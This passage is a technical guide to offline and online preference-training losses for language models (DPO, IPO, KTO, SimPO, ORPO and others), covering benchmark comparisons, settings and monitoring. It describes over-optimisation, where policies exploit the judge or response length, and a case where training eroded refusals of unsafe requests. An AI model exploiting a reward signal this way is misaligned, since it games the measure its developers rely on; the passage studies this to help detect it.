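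The hinge loss provides a more direct test of whether those pairs matter. The version of SLiC used in practice, SLiC-HF, differs from the one in the table. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, give it as

max(0, γ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_w | x).

SLiC-HF needs pairs but no reference policy. The last term of its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Once a pair has passed the margin γ, only this term still has a gradient, so a large λ can turn the later part of training into plain imitation. RePO, proposed by Wu and colleagues, drops the imitation term and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Pairs past the margin then have zero gradient, and their share rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. Policies trained from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B still won 51.1% and 66.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, a similar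 loss that keeps training on every pair, did about as well, so leaving out pairs that were already separated did little harm in these runs. Raising the margin to keep more pairs active helped at first and then hurt.

### Single responses marked good or bad

The losses so far need two responses to the same prompt. A developer may instead have single responses with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with such data. Let u be log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the log-ratio of one response. The loss is

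- λ_D σ(−τ(u − k)) for a response marked good, and
- λ_U σ(τ(u − k)) for a response marked bad.

Here k, an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, is the neutral point. Training raises the log-ratio of good responses above k and lowers that of bad ones below it. λ_D weights the good responses and λ_U the bad ones (*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, 2026). If nine in ten responses are good, setting λ_U to nine times λ_D gives both classes the same total weight. KTO has three hyperparameters to tune and IPO has one, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026).

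KTO can also use paired data. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) split each pair of emotional-support replies into a good and a bad example and removed duplicates. KTO worked on these data, as did DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO on the original pairs. But splitting discards the information about which replies were compared, so a poor reply becomes a "good" example if it was paired with a worse one.

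Like DPO, KTO needs the reference policy, and it also needs extra computation to estimate k. Its weak point is the sigmoid, which is steepest at the neutral point and nearly flat three units away on either side, so a response the policy gets badly wrong receives as little gradient as one it gets clearly right. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the example is merely difficult, the policy may never learn it. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that training does not minimise the stated loss exactly, because the gradient skips some of the loss's factors, and that this could in principle prevent convergence.

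### Losses without a reference policy

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), SimPO (simple preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) do not use a reference model, but this saves only a modest amount of memory. A frozen model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Training all the weights of a policy of the same size with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, so removing the reference saves about a ninth of the total, before counting activations. Because the pairs never change in offline training, a developer can also compute the two reference log-probabilities for each pair once, store them and unload the reference. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so switching the matrices off recovers the reference without a second copy of the model.

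A more important difference is that the gap h measures only change since the start of training, while a loss without a reference compares the responses' current probabilities directly.

**CPO** applies the logistic loss to the plain difference in log-probabilities and adds an imitation term, as *SimPER* (2025) describes:

−log σ(τ log π(y_w | x) − τ log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_w | x).

CPO has no reference model, so τ only scales the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. CPO needs pairs in which the chosen response is good enough to imitate. Its typical problem is overly long responses. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so a long chosen response starts with a log-probability far below that of the rejected one. These pairs receive the largest gradients, which could teach the policy to write at length. Zhao, Winata and colleagues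 (2024) found in *RainbowPO* that CPO's responses were on average 8% longer than DPO's and 25% longer than SimPO's.

**SimPO** divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|, and requires a margin γ:

−log σ(τ log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − τ log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| − γ).

SimPO needs only preference pairs and one model in memory. But it scores a response by its average log-probability per token, which can favour a longer response that the model is less likely to write. Suppose the helpful answer about eggs has 16 tokens and the evasive one has 6, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −14 and −11. The averages are −0.88 and −1.83, so SimPO scores the helpful answer 0.96 nats per token higher before any training. Wu and colleagues ran SimPO on Llama 3 8B with τ = 10 and a target difference of 0.3 nats per token. With these settings, the egg pair would have a gradient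 weight of 0.001, compared with 0.95 for a pair with equal averages. The pair would therefore have almost no effect on training, although the model is about 20 times as likely to write the evasive answer as the helpful one.

SimPO also has nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training it to convergence is never feasible. Zhao and colleagues interpret the margin as replacing the missing reference with an imaginary policy that ranks every pair correctly by the same amount. When they mixed this policy with the real reference, the length-controlled win rate rose to 47.5%, from 44.3% for length-normalised DPO with the real reference alone. Adding a margin to ordinary DPO lowered its win rate.

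**ORPO** combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let p be the response's average per-token probability, e^(log π(y | x) / |y|). The loss is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log(p_w / (1 − p_w)) − log(p_l / (1 − p_l))).

ORPO is appealing because it can start from a base model with no separate fine-tuning stage, but its first term, which imitates the chosen response, may overwhelm its second, the preference term. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. One-stage ORPO won 14.8% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Starting from a fine-tuned model, ORPO won 13.4% with the imitation term and 24.1% without it, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. ORPO's preference term was therefore competitive, but only in a two-stage procedure. Zhao and colleagues found that adding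 an imitation term to length-normalised DPO lowered its score by 4.4 points.

### Comparisons on language models

Four controlled studies include IPO. Zhao and colleagues and *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the response to each of 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used ArenaHard, another instruction-following benchmark with a model as judge. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. All figures are percentages.

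| Loss | Zhao and colleagues: Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Deng and colleagues: Llama 3 8B Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Gorbatovski and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | Li: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.9 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 52.4 |
| Hinge or SLiC | – | 12.3 | – | 49.9 |
| KTO | 35.6 | 14.2 | – | 50.5 |
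| CPO | 31.9 | 10.8 | – | 51.4 |
| ORPO | 22.9 | – | 20.9 (two-stage) | 53.9 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 38.2 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the losses most evenly, trying at least six values of τ and four learning rates for each. DPO and IPO scored about the same on ArenaHard, with confidence intervals of nearly two points either way. They also scored about the same on a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 91.2% and 91.4%. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the eight losses.

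IPO did worse than DPO in the two AlpacaEval 2 columns. Deng and colleagues tested four combinations of model and data, and DPO led by 3.3 to 6.5 points in all of them. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the two never differed by more than 0.4. Deng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but they were also proposing a competing method. Zhao and colleagues, who were also proposing a competing method, searched settings for DPO and IPO separately. After three epochs, switching DPO to the squared loss lowered the score by 2.4 points with GPT-4 as judge but raised it by 0.4 with Llama 3 70B as judge, so part of IPO's deficit depends on which model judges.

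The way the pairs were built may also have put IPO at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues paired the best and worst of five sampled responses, whereas IPO's derivation assumes two independent draws. This can't be the whole explanation, because IPO also trailed when Deng and colleagues used a standard public dataset with their base models. DPO also did better on Zhao and colleagues' pairs even though, in another respect, they are the case for which Azar and colleagues designed IPO, since a reward model always makes the same choice between the same two responses. This is probably because a few epochs of training on shared parameters stop h from growing without limit. The failure in the bandit experiments is real, but an ordinary run may be too short to produce it.

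SimPO's results vary the most. It leads the first three columns and comes last in the fourth, possibly because of its settings. Li used τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so by the formula in the paper the chosen response must lead by 5 nats per token to reach the margin. In the Llama runs of Wu and colleagues, the target was 0.3, and results improved steadily as τ rose from 1 to 10. Yet with the same settings as before, SimPO came first in Li's comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 81.4% for IPO, so a ranking on a small model is a poor guide to the ranking on a larger one.

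Li's main claim is that none of 19 alternatives significantly beats DPO, but the test was too weak to show that they are equivalent. Each loss had five runs, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the correction for multiple comparisons set the threshold at p < 0.0026. IPO led DPO by 2.6 points and would have needed a lead of about six to pass. A bug also prevented the random seed from changing the data order. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with identical final values, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy that the paper reports for each. After fixing the bug, Li retrained a few methods with three seeds each, and IPO scored 52.2% against DPO's 49.1%, a difference several times the spread between seeds. However, every loss ran at its default settings, so the result favours IPO over DPO only at this model size and with τ = 0.1 for both, a value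 that regularises the two losses to different degrees.

The gap between methods also depends on the benchmark. Five methods, including DPO, KTO and SimPO, differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, which has harder problems. Li attributes much of the GSM8K gap to whether the model writes its answer in the expected format.

A more consistent pattern is that pairwise losses tend to outperform pointwise ones. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between two scores. Pointwise losses push each response's score up or down on its own. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested four of each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise losses would outscore all four pointwise ones once in 70 times. Mistral 7B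 showed the same split, but results with a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift both scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. KTO was not among the eight, but it is pointwise, so these results are a reason to keep paired data in pairs rather than split it up for KTO.

These studies do not show which losses developers use for released models. Zhao and colleagues named the Llama and Mistral families in 2024 as examples of DPO's success. Researchers were still using IPO in 2026, when Reddy, Yang and Zhai, in *BiasGRPO*, trained the small model Phi-2 with it to reduce social bias. They cited an earlier finding that IPO was the most effective DPO variant for this purpose. The IPO-trained model did better than Phi-2 without this training, but an online reinforcement learning method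 did better still. Their results list the IPO run under "DPO", so when a published recipe names DPO, readers may need to check the code to see which loss it used.

### A starting point for each kind of data

For ordinary pairs, the evidence supports starting with DPO and tuning τ separately for IPO. The case for choosing IPO outright is strongest when the dataset is small, each pair has one label, and training makes many passes over the data, but that case rests on theory and the bandit experiments. In the table, "available" includes reference log-probabilities computed in advance.

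| Data | Labels | Reference policy | Start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Several per pair, with some disagreement | Available | DPO | Chosen responses become less likely |
| Pairs | One per pair, few passes over the data | Available | DPO, then IPO with its own τ | Comparing the two at equal τ |
| Pairs, small dataset | One per pair, many passes | Available | IPO | Updates that narrow correctly ranked pairs |
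| Pairs | Many probably wrong at random | Available | A noise-corrected loss | Systematic errors remain |
| Pairs | Mostly reliable | No room in memory | SimPO | Sensitive to τ, γ and length of training |
| Pairs with chosen responses worth imitating, base model only | Mostly reliable | None | ORPO, if a separate fine-tuning stage is impossible | Imitation outweighs the preferences |
| Single responses | Good or bad | Available | KTO | Poorly set class weights |

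## Setting the regularisation and checking for overfitting

A value of τ that works in one implementation of IPO can be badly wrong in another. Published versions of the loss differ in their target and in the size of their gradient, and some code divides log-probabilities by the length of the response. Together, these differences can change the effective regularisation several hundredfold.

### Four versions of the squared loss

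Here are four versions of the loss at τ = 0.1.

| Loss | Target for h (nats) | Loss at h = 0 | Slope at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 5 | 25 | −10 |
| τ(h − 1/(2τ))² | 5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| (τh − 1/2)² | 5 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| (τh − 1)² | 10 | 1 | −0.2 |

The first three have the same minimum. The last is Tang and colleagues' version, which has twice the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this version, so its τ of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 in the usual form.

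You can tell which version a program uses from its first logged loss. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so h is 0 for every pair and this loss should match one of the values in the third column.

Adam largely cancels the differences in slope, but they still matter when the program also clips gradients. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for the TRL library gives a default gradient-norm limit of 1. With the first version of the loss, the gradient may exceed this limit at almost every step. Clipping then gives every batch the same weight, however far its pairs are from the target. As the gaps close, updates don't start to shrink until the gradient falls below the limit.

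### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

IPO's derivation uses the probability of a whole response, whose logarithm is a sum over tokens. At τ = 0.1, the target is therefore 5 nats for the whole response, or 0.025 nats per token if both responses are 200 tokens long. If the code averages the log-probabilities instead, the same τ sets a target of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over the whole response. Restoring the original target would require τ = 20.

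A policy can hardly reach a margin of 5 nats per token just by making good responses more likely, because no log-probability can rise above zero. In the egg example, the helpful answer has 16 tokens and a log-probability of −14 under the reference, or −0.875 per token. Even a policy that always gave this answer would gain only 0.875 nats per token. The other 4.1 would have to come from the six-token evasive answer, whose log-probability would have to fall from −11 to about −36. With summed log-probabilities, raising the helpful answer's log-probability from −14 to −9 would be enough. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens at an ordinary τ therefore makes the policy learn mostly by making rejected responses less likely.

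Averaging also invalidates the derivation when the two responses differ in length, because dividing the log-ratios by different lengths stops log Z from cancelling when one is subtracted from the other. However, averaging keeps pairs of long responses, whose gaps tend to be large, from dominating the squared loss.

TRL introduced the IPO loss in version 0.7.5, according to the release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. Version 0.7.11 corrected the loss to make results consistent, according to *DPO important fixes*. In 2025, and still in March 2026, Hugging Face documented that TRL averaged log-probabilities for IPO but summed them for DPO. The same pages described TRL's parameter beta as the reciprocal of the gap, which would put the target at 1/τ instead of 1/(2τ). Hugging Face has since dropped both statements. Its current documentation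 identifies beta with IPO's τ and gives a default of 0.1, but doesn't specify whether the loss uses sums or averages.

Users can test whether a library sums or averages log-ratios over tokens by computing the loss on a single pair whose responses differ in length. The policy and the reference must be different models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, or h will be 0 under both conventions. With the log-ratios from the egg example, +0.8 over 16 tokens and −1.7 over 6, the summed gap is 2.5 nats and the averaged gap is 0.33. For the first version of the loss, the library will output 6.25 if it sums and 21.8 if it averages.

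### Zero loss with the wrong ranking

Suppose that training brings a pair exactly to its target, so that its IPO loss is zero. The policy's own preference between the two responses is then

log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) + 1/(2τ).

If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, the policy still favours that response at zero loss. The reference favours the evasive answer about eggs by 3 nats. With τ = 0.1, the target shift towards the helpful answer is 5 nats, so the helpful answer ends up 2 nats ahead. With τ = 0.25, the target shift is only 2 nats, so the evasive answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the helpful one. Correcting the ranking would take a shift of more than 3 nats, and the IPO loss penalises any shift beyond the target.

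Reference gaps are often much larger than this, because long responses have low probabilities. If the chosen response has 250 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both average −0.8 nats per token, the rejected response's log-probability under the reference is 40 nats higher. IPO would reverse this ranking only with τ below 0.0125. DPO has no finite target, but at τ = 0.1 its loss on the pair would have to fall from 0.693 to 0.018 before the ranking changed.

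Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a public collection of preference data, Zephyr 7B DPO reached 42%, or 54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. Three other models, trained with DPO or RLHF, scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% with the division. They calculate that a model that perfectly optimised Zephyr's objective on the true preference proportions would reach 99% without the division at a typical τ. They also prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference can make it virtually impossible for DPO and its variants to correct the ranking, and in their experiments training rarely reversed a ranking.

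The "reward accuracy" that training libraries report is the share of pairs with h above zero, so it can be close to 100% while ranking accuracy is below 50%.

A low ranking accuracy alone is not a reason to reject a policy. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, and each extra token lowers a response's probability. A policy can write long answers most of the time even though each is less likely than a particular short answer, because there are many more possible long answers. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate while the policy was close to its reference, but that the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it.

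### Where the lost probability goes

A pair can reach its target gap and have the right ranking even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the helpful answer about eggs from −14 to −16 and that of the evasive one from −11 to −18. The log-ratio gap is at its target of 5 nats, so the IPO loss is zero, and the helpful answer is 2 nats ahead. But the helpful answer is now 7.4 times less likely than before training, and because the gradient is zero, training on this pair won't raise its probability again. The probability lost by both answers has moved to other responses, which may be absent from the data.

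Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as training that reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Hugging Face now tells users that DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses by making the rejected ones less likely instead of making the chosen ones more likely.

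Razin and colleagues first tested displacement in the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the results over ten runs. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted harmlessly to variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results, so its finite target does not prevent displacement.

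An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" with "Never". The model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the prompt. Give "Yes" the vector (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0) and "Never" (−2, 1). To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", a gradient step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is (1, −1). If we ignore changes to the token vectors themselves, a step of size ε changes the scores as follows:

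- "Yes" gains ε.
- "No" loses ε.
- "Never" loses 3ε.

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2ε, as the loss requires, but only "Yes" has become more probable. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other, and the difference between their vectors points towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the token positions of the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

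S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing it requires running the model on both responses but no training, so a developer can score a dataset before training begins. The score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures based on hidden vectors or shared tokens did not.

Lowering the probability of any one long response hardly matters, because it has so little to begin with, but the same update can also lower the probability of similar responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training reduced the loss, but it also shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

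A falling log-probability for chosen responses is often normal. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these responses look roughly like samples from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues note that the average of log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). A KL divergence can't be negative, so this average has to fall once the policy moves away from the reference. As the average fell in their experiments, the win rate first rose and then declined. The fall alone is therefore an unreliable warning sign, and someone has to read the policy's outputs to tell benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

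Some of the lost probability may go to text that never ends. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a language model can put a tiny probability on each of many infinitely long strings, which together can take up a large share of the total. A rise in the fraction of samples that hit the length limit would be a sign of this.

### The offline penalty and the KL divergence

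IPO penalises h² only on the recorded pairs, so large changes elsewhere can go unpenalised. In the three-response example from the derivation, a policy can meet the target whether it leaves the unseen third response at a probability of one third or raises it to 90%. The loss is zero in both cases, but the KL divergence from the reference is 0.02 nats in the first and 0.71 in the second.

Jiang and colleagues object that preference data usually leave such freedom. Rafailov and colleagues, who make the same point, tested whether training leads to a harmless policy. They built a small decision tree with three actions at every step, fine-tuned a recurrent network on one preferred path, and then trained it on a single comparison between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data, and the probability of both compared paths fell.

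One can measure the KL divergence directly by sampling a response from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, computing log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) summed over the response's tokens, and averaging the results. Individual values can be negative, so a handful of samples is not enough. This requires generating text, which offline training otherwise avoids, but only at checkpoints.

When the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference, the training logs also provide an estimate of the reverse quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π), without extra computation. The estimate is the negative of the average log-ratio of the chosen responses. It rises sharply when the policy stops producing something the reference used to write, but it can miss a new kind of response that the policy has started producing, because the logs contain no examples of it.

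### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation happens when the policy finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in both. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of τ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at the end of one epoch and at four points before that.

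For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The runs with weak regularisation reached their best win rate after only 25% of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. At the same τ, models trained with IPO moved less from their reference than those trained with DPO and SLiC, and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. At 6.9 billion parameters, the IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

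Part of IPO's advantage comes from comparing the losses at equal τ, since Tang and colleagues found little difference between them when each had its own τ. IPO is still easier to control, because τ limits the gap in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses, but an IPO run can over-optimise too.

The win rates followed a formula that earlier researchers had found for reward models. With d the square root of the KL divergence,

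R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a developer with a few checkpoints on both sides of the peak can estimate the best divergence. The formula gives zero at d = 0, so the starting win rate has to be subtracted before fitting. It halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form has no special standing.

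Ordinary training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, loss and reward accuracy had little relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within any one model size. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss therefore does not prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a sampled response's length explained its log-ratio against the reference. The link was strongest in the smallest model and in runs with strong regularisation. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature of the data. A high τ therefore reduces the policy's total movement, but a larger share of that movement can go into length. A separate penalty on length changed the trade-off between win rate and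 divergence, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

These were small models from an old family, although the appendix reports similar trends for Gemma 2 2B and for a dialogue dataset. Quality will peak at a different point for a stronger model. Other work has also found that quality rises and then falls, for example when Wu and colleagues increased RePO's margin on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in 2025.

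### A procedure for the sweep

These results support choosing τ, the learning rate and the training length together, based on the quality of the responses the policy generates. The numbers below are starting points for ordinary offline training.

1. Check which version of the loss the code uses and whether it sums or averages log-probabilities.
2. Choose values of τ by their targets. With summed log-probabilities, targets of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nats correspond to τ = 0.25, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. If the code averages over about 200 tokens, multiply each τ by 200.
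3. Combine each τ with three learning rates. Hugging Face sets a default of 10^−6 for training all the weights and suggests about 10^−5 for small added matrices such as LoRA. Going about three times lower and three times higher covers a reasonable range.
4. Train for one epoch and save at least eight checkpoints. TRL's defaults are three epochs, a checkpoint every 500 steps and no evaluation. With 60,000 pairs in batches of 64, a quarter of an epoch is only 234 steps, so the best policy could come and go before the first save.
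5. Generate responses to a fixed set of prompts from every checkpoint, and plot the win rate against the KL divergence.
6. Among the checkpoints whose win rates are within the error of the best, take the one with the lowest divergence, and test it again on new prompts.
7. If that checkpoint came early in its run, train again for exactly that number of steps. TRL lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the planned run, so an early checkpoint has never had the small final updates.

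The second test in step 6 matters because the sweep produces 120 checkpoints. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look five or six points better than it is. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

Comparing h with its target also shows whether τ influenced the run. If h stopped at 3 nats when the target was 50, the learning rate and the number of steps determined the result, and τ had almost no effect. With Adam, a run at τ = 0.001 would then look nearly the same as one at τ = 0.01, because the slope of the loss barely changes between 0 and 3 nats in either. Such a run may produce a good policy, but its τ will not carry over to a longer run.

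### What to log

TRL multiplies the log-ratios by τ before recording them as rewards, so dividing the rewards by τ gives the log-ratios in nats. The separate values for the chosen and rejected responses are the most useful, because the margin shows only their difference. Under IPO the margin should level off near the target. Under any of these losses it can rise while the responses get worse, although earlier versions of Hugging Face's documentation described a rising margin as a sign that the model was improving.

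| What to log | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Median and spread of h, on training and held-out pairs | Training pairs near the target, held-out pairs near zero | The policy has memorised the pairs |
| Log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses, separately | Both fall steeply while h is on target | Displacement, so read samples |
| Reward accuracy on held-out pairs | Falls while training accuracy rises | Overfitting to the training labels |
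| Ranking accuracy | Falls while reward accuracy rises | Displacement or large reference gaps |
| KL divergence on the policy's samples | Rises while the win rate is flat or falling | Over-optimisation |
| Length of samples, and the share that reach the limit | Both rise steadily | The policy is exploiting length, or no longer ends its responses |
| Refusal rate on unsafe prompts | Falls after training on refusals | Catastrophic displacement |
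| Norm of the gradient before clipping | Above the limit at nearly every step | Clipping sets the size of the updates |

The mean of the gap h can be on target even when a run has failed, so the spread of h belongs in the log as well. Suppose τ is 0.1, half the pairs have a gap of 10 nats, and the other half are still at 0. The mean is exactly on the target of 5, but the loss is 25, the same as before training. If every pair were at 5 nats, the mean would be the same but the loss would be zero.

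Developers should also break down the win rate by how well the reference policy already answered each prompt. Given the trade-off that Hu and colleagues proved, a policy with an overall win rate of 55% may have become worse on a class of prompts that it answered well before training.

### Remedies and their evidence

**Stopping early** has the most direct support. Several runs by Rafailov and colleagues reached their best policy after a quarter of an epoch, and stopping there would have required only the evaluations needed to find the peak. The decision has to be based on the win rate of sampled responses, because the loss did not reliably track it. If the judge that computes the win rate also labelled the training pairs, the win rate and the labels may share the same errors, so a second judge or a human check is safer.

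**Filtering out pairs** with high CHES scores prevented the collapse in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The drawback is that similar pairs sometimes contain the distinction a developer most wants to teach, such as between a correct proof and one with a single wrong step. The score may also partly sort pairs by length, because its sums are not divided by length. It is sensible to start by inspecting the highest-scoring pairs, and then to compare a filtered run with one that drops the same number of pairs at random.

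**Adding a likelihood term** for the chosen responses, −λ log π(y_w | x), directly counteracts displacement, and Razin and colleagues' theory explains why it helps. But the previous section described two studies in which such a term lowered benchmark scores. It works best when the chosen responses are good enough to imitate. TRL can combine it with IPO, but the right weight depends on the conventions described at the start of this section. At τ = 0.1, the preference term's initial gradient on the chosen log-probability is 0.05 under DPO and 10 under the first version of IPO. A summed likelihood term with λ = 1 is therefore 20 times as strong as DPO's preference term and a tenth as strong as IPO's. If the IPO code averages over 200 tokens, its gradient also falls to 0.05. In every version of IPO, the likelihood term dominates as the gaps approach their target.

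**Calibrated losses** are meant to set the level of each log-probability as well as the gap between them. A simple form would replace the IPO target with two, a log-ratio of +1/(4τ) for the chosen response and −1/(4τ) for the rejected one. Related options in TRL include NCA, which Hugging Face describes as optimising the absolute likelihood of each response, and a version of APO, which it describes as raising the likelihood of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. These losses rule out solutions in which both log-probabilities fall. However, if the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio cannot be positive, so they cannot all reach a positive target. Losses that push each score separately also did worse than pairwise ones with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

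In IPO, raising τ usually reduces a high KL divergence because it lowers the target for every pair. However, it also leaves more pairs in the reference model's order, and it does not control which responses gain the displaced probability. If samples have become longer or no longer include refusals while h is still below its target, changing the data is more likely to help than changing τ. Sampling new responses during training also addresses displacement, because a judge can then label the responses that have gained probability.

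## Moving from a fixed dataset to online training

The IPO loss can be applied to any pair of responses to the same prompt, so online training can use the same loss with a steady supply of new pairs and a judge to label them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) described this method, called online IPO. Its judge is a preference model trained on human comparisons before policy training starts.

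### The online IPO update

Each update takes four steps:

1. Sample two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt from the current policy, independently of each other.
2. Run the preference model to get p, the probability that y is better than y′.
3. Compute the IPO loss twice, once with y as the chosen response and once with y′, and add the results with weights p and 1 − p.
4. Change the policy's parameters to reduce this loss, treating y, y′ and p as fixed data.

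The next update starts again at step 1 with the changed policy.

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of h, so the loss in step 3 is

p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))² = h² − (2p − 1)h/τ + 1/(4τ²).

The loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). When p is 1, this is the usual target of 1/(2τ). When p is 0.7, the target is 0.4/(2τ), so at τ = 0.1 it is 2 nats instead of 5. When p is 0.5, the target is zero, and the loss pulls the odds between the two responses back to their value under the reference policy.

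A probability used in this way is a soft label. A hard label records only which response was chosen. If it were drawn with probability p, the loss would be the same on average, but each pair's target would be either 5 or −5 nats. Online training rarely produces the same long response twice, so this noise could average out only across different pairs.

Soft labels make an even bigger difference to DPO. With p = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, DPO's best gap is log(0.7/0.3)/τ, or 8.5 nats, whereas a single hard label would push it towards infinity. The original argument for IPO concerned preferences that look unanimous, so it is much weaker when the judge returns probabilities between 0 and 1. The two losses still differ when a preference is nearly certain. At p = 0.99 with the same τ, DPO's best gap is 46 nats and IPO's is 4.9.

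Calandriello and colleagues use a simpler form of the loss in their code. Multiplying by τ and dropping the constant leaves τh² − (2p − 1)h. The gap h is the policy's log-probability difference minus the reference's, and the reference's part does not depend on the parameters being trained. Dropping that part of the second term gives

τh² − (2p − 1)[log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x)].

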